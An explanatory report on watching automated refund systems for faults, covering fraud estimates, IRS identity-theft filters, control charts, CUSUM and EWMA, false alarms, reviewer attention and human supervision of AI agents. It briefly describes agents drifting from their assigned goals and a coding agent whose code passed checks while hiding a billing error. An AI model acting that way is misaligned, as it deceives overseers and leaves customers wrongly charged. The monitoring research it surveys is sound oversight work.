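In the same survey, people who deal with false disputes from real customers rated monitoring transaction data and checking order histories among their most effective methods. These ratings are opinions, not measured detection rates. The false-alarm rates are also merchants' own estimates. About 65% put theirs between 2% and 10%, but the question was about orders they had wrongly suspected, not refunds. Visa also sells fraud-prevention services.

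Trade groups and payment companies recommend combining several signals. The US National Retail Federation (NRF) suggests continuing to refund most shoppers immediately and giving a small set of flagged returns extra review before the refund goes out. Mastercard promotes AI tools that give a warning at the point of return. Stripe's *Refund abuse* points out that scattered records make this harder.

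Estimates of the money lost to refund fraud often count suspected fraud as actual losses. Home of Direct Commerce's *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* reports that ReBound Returns, a company that manages returns for shops, found £29 million of "potentially" fraudulent returns between July 2025 and May 2026. Someone would have to investigate the flagged returns and count how many were fraudulent to calculate the actual loss or the precision of the flags.

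The best official figures come from tax refunds. The US tax office, the IRS, screens returns for identity theft, in which a criminal claims a refund in someone else's name. In the 2025 filing season it had 76 filters for this, whose criteria included minimum dollar amounts. The IRS generally holds refunds on the returns they select until it has confirmed who filed. TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026), an audit by the office that oversees the IRS, found that 52% of the returns selected in 2024 were legitimate, compared with an average of 59% for 2018 to 2022.

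The other 48% were not necessarily fraudulent. Of the 4.4 million returns that the filters selected in calendar year 2024, the IRS had confirmed only 185,000 as identity theft by late December. Another 2.4 million were legitimate, and about 1.8 million belonged to neither group. Precision was between 4% and 45%, depending on how many of those 1.8 million prove to be identity theft.

The false alarms affected only 1.4% of all returns filed that year, and by the IRS's count the filters protected $4.2 billion in 2024. But once a taxpayer had proved her identity, she waited another 13 days on average for the IRS to post her return.

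TIGTA also reports that the IRS widened some filters to include a type of return they had left out. The IRS then selected 263,000 returns of that type, up from 78,000, and the share that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%. About 62% of the added selections were therefore legitimate. The wider filters were less accurate, as they are when a shop lowers its threshold from $500 to $200.

Filters that compare a claim with other records also need those records in time. In the 2024 filing season, 20 million tax returns reported income from pensions and similar plans. For 15 million of them, the IRS did not yet have the payer's statement when the taxpayer filed, because payers have until 31 March to send it and the season opens in January. Those returns claimed more than $46 billion in refunds. Similarly, a shop that pays refunds as soon as customers ask, before the warehouse has scanned the parcel,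 can't compare their claims with what they sent back.

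## Spikes in approval rates and refund volumes

Faults that stay below the limits on single refunds can still show up in daily totals and rates. These figures also vary when nothing is wrong, so the shop needs a baseline (each figure's expected level and normal variation) and a rule for how far a figure must move from it to trigger an alert.

### The three parts of refund value

Refund value is the product of three numbers:

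refund value = requests × approval rate × average refund

The example shop receives 10,000 refund requests a day and approves 70% of them at an average of $60, so it refunds $420,000 a day. If that total triggers an alert, the supervisor can't tell from the alert alone whether the number of requests, the approval rate or the average refund has changed.

| What rises | What may have gone wrong | A harmless cause |
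|---|---|---|
| Requests | A batch of kettles leaks | Customers return Christmas gifts in January |
| Approval rate | The agent stops checking proof of delivery | A recall makes more customers eligible |
| Average refund | The software stops deducting restocking fees, or customers inflate their claims | The shop starts selling sofas |

A rise in refund requests usually comes from the goods or the customers, and the software may still be deciding every case correctly. A jump in the approval rate is more likely to mean that the software's decisions have changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on monitoring these models, lists several places a change can start, including the model, its tools, the users' requests and the policy on what to refuse.

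Refund value is the number of requests multiplied by the approval rate and the average refund. If several of these change at once, logarithms show how much each contributed, because they turn the multiplication into addition. Suppose refund value reaches $500,000, with 10,500 requests, an approval rate of 74% and an average refund of $64.35. Refund value is then 1.19 times its normal level, with requests at 1.05 times theirs, the approval rate at 1.057 times and the average refund at 1.073 times. Dividing the logarithm of each part's ratio by the logarithm of 1.19 attributes 28% of the rise to requests, 32% to the approval rate and 40% to the average refund.

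Two changes can also cancel out in the daily refund value. During a sale, the average refund might fall to $54 while a fault pushes the approval rate to 77.8%. The daily value would stay at $420,000, even though the software would be approving 778 more requests a day than usual.

Falls in these figures can also indicate problems. A lower approval rate may mean that the software is wrongly refusing customers, and a drop in payments while approvals hold steady suggests that refunds are stuck at the payment service.

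A real outage shows how splitting a total into parts helps locate a fault. Porcelli (2025), in *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection*, tested a monitoring method on records from TIPS, a European system that settles instant bank payments. The method divides each payment's processing time into two phases inside TIPS and one outside it, when TIPS waits for the receiving bank. During an incident on 11 August 2023, the number of settled payments fell by 78.62%. The outside phase lengthened from under a second to more than ten seconds, while the inside phases hardly changed. This pointed to an external fault, and specialists confirmed that a network provider had caused it. Porcelli simulated the other four incidents in the evaluation on a test system.

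### Baselines

Refund requests vary by weekday and month. If Mondays usually bring 30% more requests than the average day, and December 20% more than the average month, the example shop should expect 10,000 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 15,600 requests on a Monday in December. A count of 16,000 is then only 2.6% above the baseline, although it is 60% above the average of 10,000. To estimate the Monday factor, the shop can divide each recent Monday's count by that week's daily average and take the median, so that one disrupted Monday has little effect.

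Comparing a period with the one just before it causes false alarms when the two fall in different seasons. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, studied a system at their own company, an online marketplace for business services. It predicted which customers would spend much less over the next six months than over the previous six, and account managers followed up on its warnings. One flagged customer was spending more than ever. When the team compared the coming six months with the same months a year earlier, the number of flagged customers fell from 119 to 79.

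The 40 customers who dropped off the list may not all have been false alarms, because the two comparisons define decline differently. Islam and Mohammed's simulation gives clearer evidence, because they knew that its customers were not declining. As they made the seasonal swings larger, the adjacent-period comparison wrongly labelled more of these customers as declining, rising from below 0.01% to 27.3%, while the year-earlier comparison's error rate stayed near zero.

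Comparing with the previous year requires more than a year of history and can miss a decline that has since levelled off. A growing business's figures also look high against last year's. If the example shop has 25% more customers than a year ago, it should expect about 25% more requests, so it needs to adjust for growth before it looks for anomalies.

Refund requests rise some time after a sale, because customers receive their goods before they send them back. Requests per order delivered in the past 30 days is a better measure than the raw number of requests. This ratio stays fairly steady when a successful sale increases both requests and deliveries, but rises when a product is faulty, such as a kettle that leaks.

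Holidays make anomalies harder to detect, even for large companies. *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (2026) describes a system that checks hundreds of millions of Amazon products for anomalies each week. In a test on 10,000 products, a holiday week raised demand for many of them at once and worsened the results of detectors trained on labelled examples. Deep-learning detectors sent too many false alarms. Amazon's existing method did better on balance, partly because staff had written their knowledge of the business into it by hand. A shop can record similar knowledge in a calendar of sales, holidays and recalls.

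When a shop changes its refund policy, it needs a new baseline, which it can estimate in advance by running last month's requests through the new rules. Suppose the return period drops from 30 days to 14, and 700 of the usual 7,000 approvals a day are for items returned between day 15 and day 30. The approval rate should fall from 70% to 63% once the new terms cover every order. If it stays at 70%, the software is probably still using the old policy.

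The shop will not know about every model change in advance. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 commercial connections to language models, from ten providers, over more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or part of one) and compared the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The results suggested that undisclosed changes were widespread, though the researchers inferred most of them from the data and could not confirm them all. The test costs about 14 cents a year per connection, so a shop whose provider exposes these probabilities could run it alongside its approval-rate chart.

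A different mix of requests can also move the approval rate when the software decides each kind of case as before:

| Type of request | Usual approval rate | Requests on a normal day | Requests after a holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned goods | 75% | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Damaged goods | 55% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Missing parcels | 70% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **All requests** | | **70% approved** | **72% approved** |

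The right baseline for the day after the holiday is 72%. The shop can calculate each day's baseline by multiplying the number of requests of each type by that type's usual approval rate, adding the results and dividing by the total number of requests.

Days with a known fault should not count towards the baseline, or the shop will treat the same fault as normal next time. A baseline that updates daily can also come to include a slow rise in wrong approvals.

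### The control chart

The oldest of the three standard methods is the control chart, which factories use to watch production. It compares each new value with fixed limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the baseline:

1. Take the usual approval rate, p, from a period without known faults.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the daily rate. If chance is the only source of variation, it is √(p × (1 − p) / n), where n is the number of requests a day.
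3. Set the limits at p plus and minus three standard deviations.
4. Send an alert when a day's rate falls outside them.

For the example shop, the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or about 0.46 percentage points, so the limits are 68.6% and 71.4%. If the courier's data feed fails and the approval rate jumps to 75%, the rate is almost 11 standard deviations above normal, and the chart shows the jump on the first full day.

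The shop could find this jump sooner by checking every hour. With about 417 requests an hour, the standard deviation rises to 2.2 points and the upper limit to 76.7%, so the approval rate would still fall below the limit in many hours. An alert would come after about five hours on average, when the shop would have paid about $6,000 in wrong refunds instead of $30,000 over a full day. Hourly checks would also raise more false alarms, because the chart would make 24 comparisons a day instead of one.

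Now suppose the software wrongly approves 50 more requests a day, raising the approval rate only to 70.5%. The extra refunds cost $3,000 a day, or more than $1 million a year. The rise is about 1.1 standard deviations, so on most days the rate stays inside the limits.

Refund value is even less revealing. Its daily standard deviation is about $7,200, because a few large refunds can shift the total, and $3,000 is only about 0.4 of that. The formula for this standard deviation is:

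√(n × (p × (m² + s²) − p² × m²))

Here m is the average refund of $60 and s is the standard deviation of single refunds, $79.

The usual measure of a chart's speed is its average run length, the average number of readings before it sends an alert. When nothing is wrong, this number should be high. According to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software company SigmaXL, a reading has a 0.27% chance of falling outside the three-standard-deviation limits by accident, or about one false alarm every 370 readings.

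A shop that worries only about excess approvals can use a one-sided chart, with just the upper limit. It gives a false alarm about once in 741 days. If the approval rate rises to 70.5%, each day has a 2.8% chance of crossing the limit, so the average detection delay is 36 days. By then the fault has cost $107,000. Half the time the alert comes within 25 days, but one time in ten it takes more than 80.

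### Moving averages and cumulative sums

A control chart treats each day separately. Three days in a row at 70.9% would not trigger an alert, although together they are strong evidence of a rise. Two later methods, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), combine evidence over time. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) credits CUSUM to Page in 1954 and EWMA to Roberts in 1959.

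The EWMA is an average that gives the most weight to recent days. JMP's *Statistical details for the EWMA control chart platform*, from another maker of statistics software, gives the formula:

today's average = λ × today's value + (1 − λ) × yesterday's average

The steps are:

1. Choose the weight λ, for example 0.2. A smaller weight gives the average a longer memory.
2. Start the average at the baseline, 70%, and update it every day.
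3. Calculate the average's own standard deviation, which settles at the daily one multiplied by √(λ / (2 − λ)). With λ = 0.2, this is a third of 0.46 points, or 0.15.
4. Send an alert when the average is more than three of these smaller standard deviations from the baseline, here above 70.46% or below 69.54%.

A CUSUM keeps a running total of how far the approval rate has exceeded its baseline:

1. Express the day's rate as z, the number of standard deviations above the baseline.
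2. Subtract an allowance, k, so that small random rises do not build up.
3. Add the result to yesterday's total. If the new total is negative, set it to zero.
4. Send an alert when the total exceeds a threshold, h.

As a formula:

today's total = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's total + z − k)

Bourazas (2026) explains in the university slides *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the size of the rise the shop wants to detect. A common choice is k = 0.5, which suits a rise of one standard deviation, with h = 5. To detect wrong refusals as well, the shop can run a second total for days below the baseline.

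In this invented run of ten days, the true approval rate has risen to 70.5%:

| Day | Approval rate | z | CUSUM (threshold 5) | EWMA (limit 70.46%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 0.87 | 0.37 | 70.08% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 1.96 | 1.84 | 70.24% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 0.22 | 1.56 | 70.22% |
| 4 | 70.7% | 1.53 | 2.58 | 70.31% |
| 5 | 70.5% | 1.09 | 3.17 | 70.35% |
| 6 | 69.9% | −0.22 | 2.46 | 70.26% |
| 7 | 70.9% | 1.96 | 3.92 | 70.39% |
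| 8 | 70.4% | 0.87 | 4.29 | 70.39% |
| 9 | 70.7% | 1.53 | **5.32** | 70.45% |
| 10 | 70.6% | 1.31 | **6.13** | **70.48%** |

No day comes near the control chart's limit of 71.4%. The CUSUM crosses its threshold on day 9 and the EWMA on day 10. The CUSUM also suggests when the fault began, since its total was last at zero just before day 1. The supervisor can check what changed around then.

The CUSUM's average delay for a rise of this size is also nine days. By then the fault has cost $27,000, about a quarter of the loss with the control chart. A one-sided CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 930 days, so it detects the rise sooner without raising more false alarms.

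The CUSUM's advantage over the control chart is largest for small changes. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* compares two-sided versions of both. The control chart needs 155 readings on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while the CUSUM needs 38. For a shift of one standard deviation, they need 44 and 10.4. A jump to 75% triggers both on the first day, so the shop gains little from a CUSUM if it is worried only about large faults.

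### When real variation is larger

The figure of 0.46 points holds only if every request has the same 70% chance of approval and no request affects another. Actual approval rates vary more from day to day, because a storm can delay thousands of parcels at once, or a video about a faulty toaster can prompt many similar claims.

If the daily approval rate really has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, limits based on 0.46 points would cause a false alarm on more than one day in three. The shop should therefore measure the standard deviation in its own past data, after allowing for weekdays, seasons and the mix of requests.

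Wider limits reduce the false alarms but slow detection. The rise to 70.5% is now only a third of a standard deviation:

| One-sided method | Delay if the rate varies by 0.46 points | Delay if it varies by 1.5 points | Loss before the alert, at 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart | 36 days | 261 days | $783,000 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 9 days | 86 days | $257,000 |

Part of the delay comes from the settings. The allowance of 0.5 standard deviations is larger than the rise, so the total tends to shrink back towards zero and crosses the threshold only after a run of unusually high days. With an allowance of k = 0.17 and a threshold of h = 11, the average delay falls to about 55 days at a similar false-alarm rate, but the loss is still about $165,000. Reducing the unexplained variation, for example with a baseline that follows the mix of requests, would help much more than changing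 the settings.

These delays also assume that one day's departure from the baseline is independent of the next day's. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a software manual, notes that the standard run lengths for the EWMA rest on the same assumption. In a shop, a courier's bad week raises the approval rate for several days, and a method that adds up evidence over time can wrongly flag this as a lasting change. The shop can test its settings by running them on a year of old data and counting the alerts.

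### Breaking the data into groups

Breaking down the approval rate by group can also shorten the detection delay. Suppose all 50 wrong approvals are for lamps, which account for 500 requests a day. The software normally approves 350 of these and now approves 400, so the rate rises from 70% to 80%. The standard deviation for a group of this size is about 2 percentage points, so the rise is almost five standard deviations. A control chart for lamps would almost certainly show it on the first day, instead of after five weeks.

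The supervisor doesn't know in advance that the fault will be in lamps, so the shop has to watch many groups, perhaps 500, covering products, couriers, countries, reasons for the request and software versions. With limits of three standard deviations on both sides, each group has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm each day. Together they produce 500 × 0.0027, or about 1.35 false alarms a day, compared with about one a year for a single chart.

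Large computer systems can generate more alerts than staff can investigate one by one. *AlertGuardian* (2026) used data from four cloud systems at one company, each with thousands of services to monitor. The systems generated hundreds of thousands of alerts a day. Each nine-day dataset contained more than 100 real incidents, and a single incident can trigger many alerts.

The simplest remedy is to widen the limits. At four standard deviations, 500 groups produce about one false alarm a month. The lamp fault would still have a more than 80% chance of triggering an alert on the first day, but smaller faults would take longer to find.

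Another method controls the share of alerts that are false. For each group, the software calculates a p-value, the probability of a departure at least that large if nothing is wrong. It ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest. To keep the expected share of false alerts below 10%, it compares the first p-value with a threshold of 10% × 1/500, the second with 10% × 2/500, and so on. It finds the last group whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then sends alerts for that group and every group ranked before it. If the groups are independent, this produces false alerts on about one fault-free day in ten. When a fault affects many groups, the method can detect more of them because the later thresholds are less strict.

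The shop can also ignore changes that are too small to matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* flagged a change only if it was large both in absolute terms and relative to the connection's past variation. The shop could similarly require a change of four standard deviations and at least $500 a day in extra refunds. The lamp fault meets both conditions, but three extra refunds for phone cases would not.

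In very small groups, the software could approve every request without triggering an alert. If a group gets 20 requests a day, the standard deviation of its approval rate is 10 points, which puts the upper limit above 100%. For such groups, the shop should combine several days of requests or use a CUSUM designed for small counts.

The shop also needs to keep the overall chart. If a fault spreads 50 wrong approvals evenly over all products, no single group changes much, and only the total can reveal the fault.

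After an alert on the total, software can help find the group responsible. *Reasoning-based Anomaly Detection Framework* (Panwar, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Apple that searches for groups or related measures whose anomalies make an anomaly in the total more likely. For example, it can trace an unusual transaction total to one country. The link is statistical and does not prove the cause, and the Apple team has not yet published a detailed evaluation of this function.

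Breaking the figures down this way matters more for AI agents than for a single formula. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) argues that alerts on overall averages are not enough for agents, because most failures in new systems come from faulty connections between their parts. A faulty link to one courier, for example, would affect only that courier's parcels. Yet Naveed and colleagues found much less monitoring research on detecting faults in subgroups than on simple thresholds.

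### Combining several measures

Some faults show up only when the supervisor looks at two measures together. Refunds for returned goods normally rise and fall with the number of parcels the warehouse scans. If refunds are two standard deviations above normal while scanned parcels are one below, neither figure is alarming alone, but the combination suggests the shop is refunding goods it hasn't received.

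The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a combination is. For two measures, its square is:

D² = (z₁² − 2r × z₁ × z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the number of standard deviations each measure is above or below normal, and r is the correlation between the measures. With r = 0.8, the refunds and parcels in this example give D² = 22.8. A common threshold for two measures is 9.2, which 1% of normal days exceed, so this day triggers an alert. If both measures were two standard deviations above normal, D² would be only 4.4, because they usually rise together.

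*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) combines this distance with moving averages to monitor AI agents. The method groups more than ten measures into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, users' experience and cost. It sends an alert if one score departs from its moving average or if the combination of all five is unusual.

To test the method, Shukla generated artificial streams of events and inserted faults into them, such as an agent drifting away from its assigned goal. These are the averages from ten runs of that fault:

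| Method | Detection delay | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Joint distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Both combined | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The combined method was faster and more accurate, but the streams were synthetic and none of the tasks involved refunds. The delays in seconds depend on how fast the simulated events arrive, so they do not apply to a shop. The paper's figures also conflict. It reports a saving of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds over fixed thresholds across all types of fault, but its goal-drift results show a saving of 6.7 seconds.

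The "real-world" part of the title refers to two weeks of logs, containing 8,400 events, from an AI assistant for office workers. Two people marked the anomalies independently and agreed closely, which suggests that people can recognise anomalies in such logs consistently. But Shukla gives no separate detection delay or false-positive rate for the logs, so they add no evidence that the method works faster or better outside a simulation.

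Shukla also differs from Roberts in using the moving average as the baseline, whereas Roberts's chart tests the average against a fixed baseline. With the recommended weight of 0.25, Shukla's baseline absorbs 90% of a lasting rise within eight readings, so the method has little time to catch a small rise.

### Stronger tests

Detection delays should be compared at equal false-alarm rates, since any method becomes faster if it sends more alerts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared detectors that try to spot when a language model starts to make things up. It set their thresholds to give the same average interval between false alarms before measuring the delays. Replacing a plain threshold with a CUSUM on the same score shortened the delay by 4.5 tokens (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.1), while using a better score shortened it by 12.9 tokens. Hallucination detection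 is far from refund monitoring, but the result supports using a CUSUM and suggests that a shop may gain even more from improving what it measures.

Apple's system has been in live use for longer. Panwar and colleagues write that it has run for more than three years and monitors thousands of business measures, including subscriptions, sales and finance. They tested it on 205 internal data series in which people had labelled about 40,000 points as normal or anomalous. Precision was 97.8%, and the system found 97.1% of the anomalies.

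These figures probably overstate how well the system would work on new data, because the team used the same series to choose its combinations of detection methods. On nine public datasets, the system did well at ranking anomalies above normal points, but its alerts were much less accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of anomalies found, was 0.97 out of 1 on Apple's data and no higher than 0.40 on any public dataset.

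The system also did poorly on steadily rising or falling measures, finding only 69.5% of the anomalies in the nine internal series of this kind. In live use, staff still have to adjust its settings by hand for series with mixed trends. A fast-growing shop should expect the same difficulty with its refund volume. Its approval rate is easier to monitor because it does not automatically rise with the number of customers.

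## False alarms and the limits of human attention

After an alert, a person has to check whether the refund was wrong. Because wrong refunds are rare, most alerts about single refunds are false, even with a good detector. The person therefore has to pick out a few errors from a long list of correct refunds.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 70 of the 7,000 refunds that the example shop pays in a day are wrong approvals. A detector catches 90% of them and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct refunds:

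| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong approvals** | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| **Correct refunds** | 346 | 6,584 | 6,930 |
| **Total** | 409 | 6,591 | 7,000 |

Precision is 63 out of 409, or about 15%. Many people would guess 90%, but that is the share of wrong approvals that the detector flags. The mistake is common enough to have a name, the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare the errors are to begin with. The general formula is:

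precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of refunds that are wrong (the base rate), d is the share of wrong refunds that the detector flags, and f is the share of correct refunds that it flags.

The detector's precision falls as the refund software improves. If the shop fixed most of the software's faults and only seven refunds a day were wrong, the same detector would catch about six of them and still raise about 350 false alarms, so its precision would fall below 2%.

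Reviewing 409 alerts at three minutes each takes more than 20 hours, which is the work of two or three people. The 63 wrong approvals are worth about $3,800, so the review still saves the shop money if reviewers cost less than about $180 an hour. This assumes that they recognise every error they see and can stop the payment in time.

### What higher precision costs

The shop can raise precision in several ways, and all of them let more wrong approvals through:

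| Change | Wrong approvals caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 346 | 15% |
| Stricter threshold, flagging 1% of correct refunds | 51 | 69 | 42% |
| Very strict threshold, flagging 0.1% | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| Check only refunds for missing parcels | 38 | 68 | 36% |
| Alert only if a second, independent detector agrees | 57 | 17 | 77% |

The two threshold rows are based on the assumption that the detector gives every refund a score, and that the scores of correct and wrong refunds form two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the first tightening is well worthwhile, since it saves more than 14 hours of review a day and catches 12 fewer wrong approvals. The next step saves only another four hours and catches 21 fewer.

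Checking only refunds for missing parcels helps if errors are more common among them. The table is based on the assumption that these refunds, 1,400 a day, include 42 of the shop's 70 wrong approvals, which makes their base rate of errors 3% instead of 1%. The check would miss the other 28 wrong approvals.

The second detector looks like the best choice, but the figures hold only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the courier's delivery records, a gap in those records will cause errors in both. A detector that used other evidence, such as the warehouse's scan of the returned parcel, would be more independent, but the shop would have to wait for the parcel before paying the refund.

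These calculations also assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong approval among the alerts. Suppose she recognises 70% of them when she has 409 alerts to review, but 90% when she has 120. She would then stop 44 wrong approvals with the original threshold and 46 with the stricter one, so the stricter threshold would protect the shop slightly better even though it flags fewer wrong approvals. Whether reviewers really become more accurate when they have fewer alerts is a question for psychology.

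### Four ways attention fails

Researchers distinguish several reasons why a reviewer may miss an error that is on her screen:

| Limit | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Responding less after many false alarms | She closes an alert without opening the order, because the last 20 were false |
| Vigilance decrement | Detecting less over a long watch | She spots a duplicate refund at nine and overlooks a similar one at eleven |
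| Prevalence effect | Missing targets because they are rare | She starts a fresh shift expecting correct refunds and passes a wrong one |
| Automation bias | Deferring to the machine | The agent's note says the customer is eligible, so she doesn't check the delivery record |

A break may help a reviewer who has watched for too long, but a well-rested reviewer can still trust the agent's note too readily.

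Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. At the example shop, where 15% of alerts are true, a reviewer who did the same would look into 15% of her alerts and find about ten of the 63 wrong approvals.

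Professionals don't always react this way. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert. A refund reviewer has more reason to skip some alerts, because she has to open several records to check one, while controllers can see the aircraft on their screens.

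The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of signals during a long watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had men watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that.

A trial covering 1.2 million women in England's breast screening programme did not find the same decline in real work. Two people in the programme examine each batch of x-rays. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) had some pairs work through the batch in opposite orders, so that the two readers' attention would be lowest on different women. Pairs found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used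 the same order, and detection did not fall as a batch went on. But a typical batch had only about 35 cases, far fewer than a day's refund alerts.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images resembling x-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when only 1% did. The example shop's alert queue, where 15% of refunds are wrong, is closest to the 10% case. A reviewer reading unfiltered refunds would be in the 1% case.

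Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people missed rare targets because they pressed the "no" key too quickly. When participants could correct their previous answer, these misses largely disappeared. But hasty key presses don't explain the misses in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 test cases into a hospital's normal breast screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they saw the same cases in a set where half had cancer. A "go back" button is easy to add and will catch some slips, but a shop shouldn't expect it to stop reviewers from missing rare errors.

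In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

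Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when it was correct and 46% when it was wrong.

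### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London clicked past hundreds of warnings and began selling far too many shares. Two British regulators fined the bank and described what the trader and the monitoring teams saw.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating a set of orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked one field that normally showed the total value, but a data feed was down, so the program multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of the real price. The field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see.

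At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the "soft" warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the warnings were "hard" blocks, which traders could not override and which stopped $248 billion of the orders. One soft warning should have shown the total value, but without the data feed it showed only that the program could not find it. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the remaining total, about $196 billion.

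The team that normally monitored such orders, and should have caught the error, had gone on leave eight minutes before the warnings appeared and handed over to a desk that usually looked after outside clients. The bank's system then generated 284 alerts within six seconds, each about an order of more than $25 million. Staff on the covering desk did not escalate them. When European share prices fell, they phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why.

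Another team monitored trading, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later. The bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the orders, and it lost $48 million.

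Citigroup's 711 lines of warnings described individual stocks, but the most important fact was that the whole set of orders was more than 7,000 times too large. The bank could also have used a hard limit on the total value of such a set, which would not have relied on the trader's attention. Its New York desk had one, set at $4 billion at the time, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident.

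### Knight Capital's 97 emails

In 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital received an accurate warning almost an hour and a half before a disaster, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

In late July 2012, a technician installed new trading code on seven of Knight Capital's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it had filled a customer's order. On 1 August, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the trading program and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

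Over the next 45 minutes, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read such messages. In the SEC's view, a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the loss. Better detection would have added little, since the emails arrived early and pointed to the faulty code. Knight needed someone responsible for reading them and acting on them. A company that automates refunds runs the same risk if its software reports a failed eligibility check to a shared inbox that no one monitors.

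Knight's risk screen was not much better. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The screen did not show the limit or send alerts, so anyone watching had to know the limit already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers started running the old function too.

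### Studies of people supervising AI agents

Researchers have begun to study how well people supervise AI agents. Some studies count the errors people catch, while others rely only on people's own accounts of how they feel or what they do.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden mistake. In one of these, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from the customer's balance.

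Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. They had been warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in 65 cases they checked further, but much of this checking could not have revealed the mistake. For the billing program, rerunning the supplied example did not expose the fault. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants saw a result that revealed the mistake but did not understand it.

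Participants' confidence did not reliably predict their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the mistake, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and about six when they missed it. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did. A shop should therefore look for reviewers who know refunds well.

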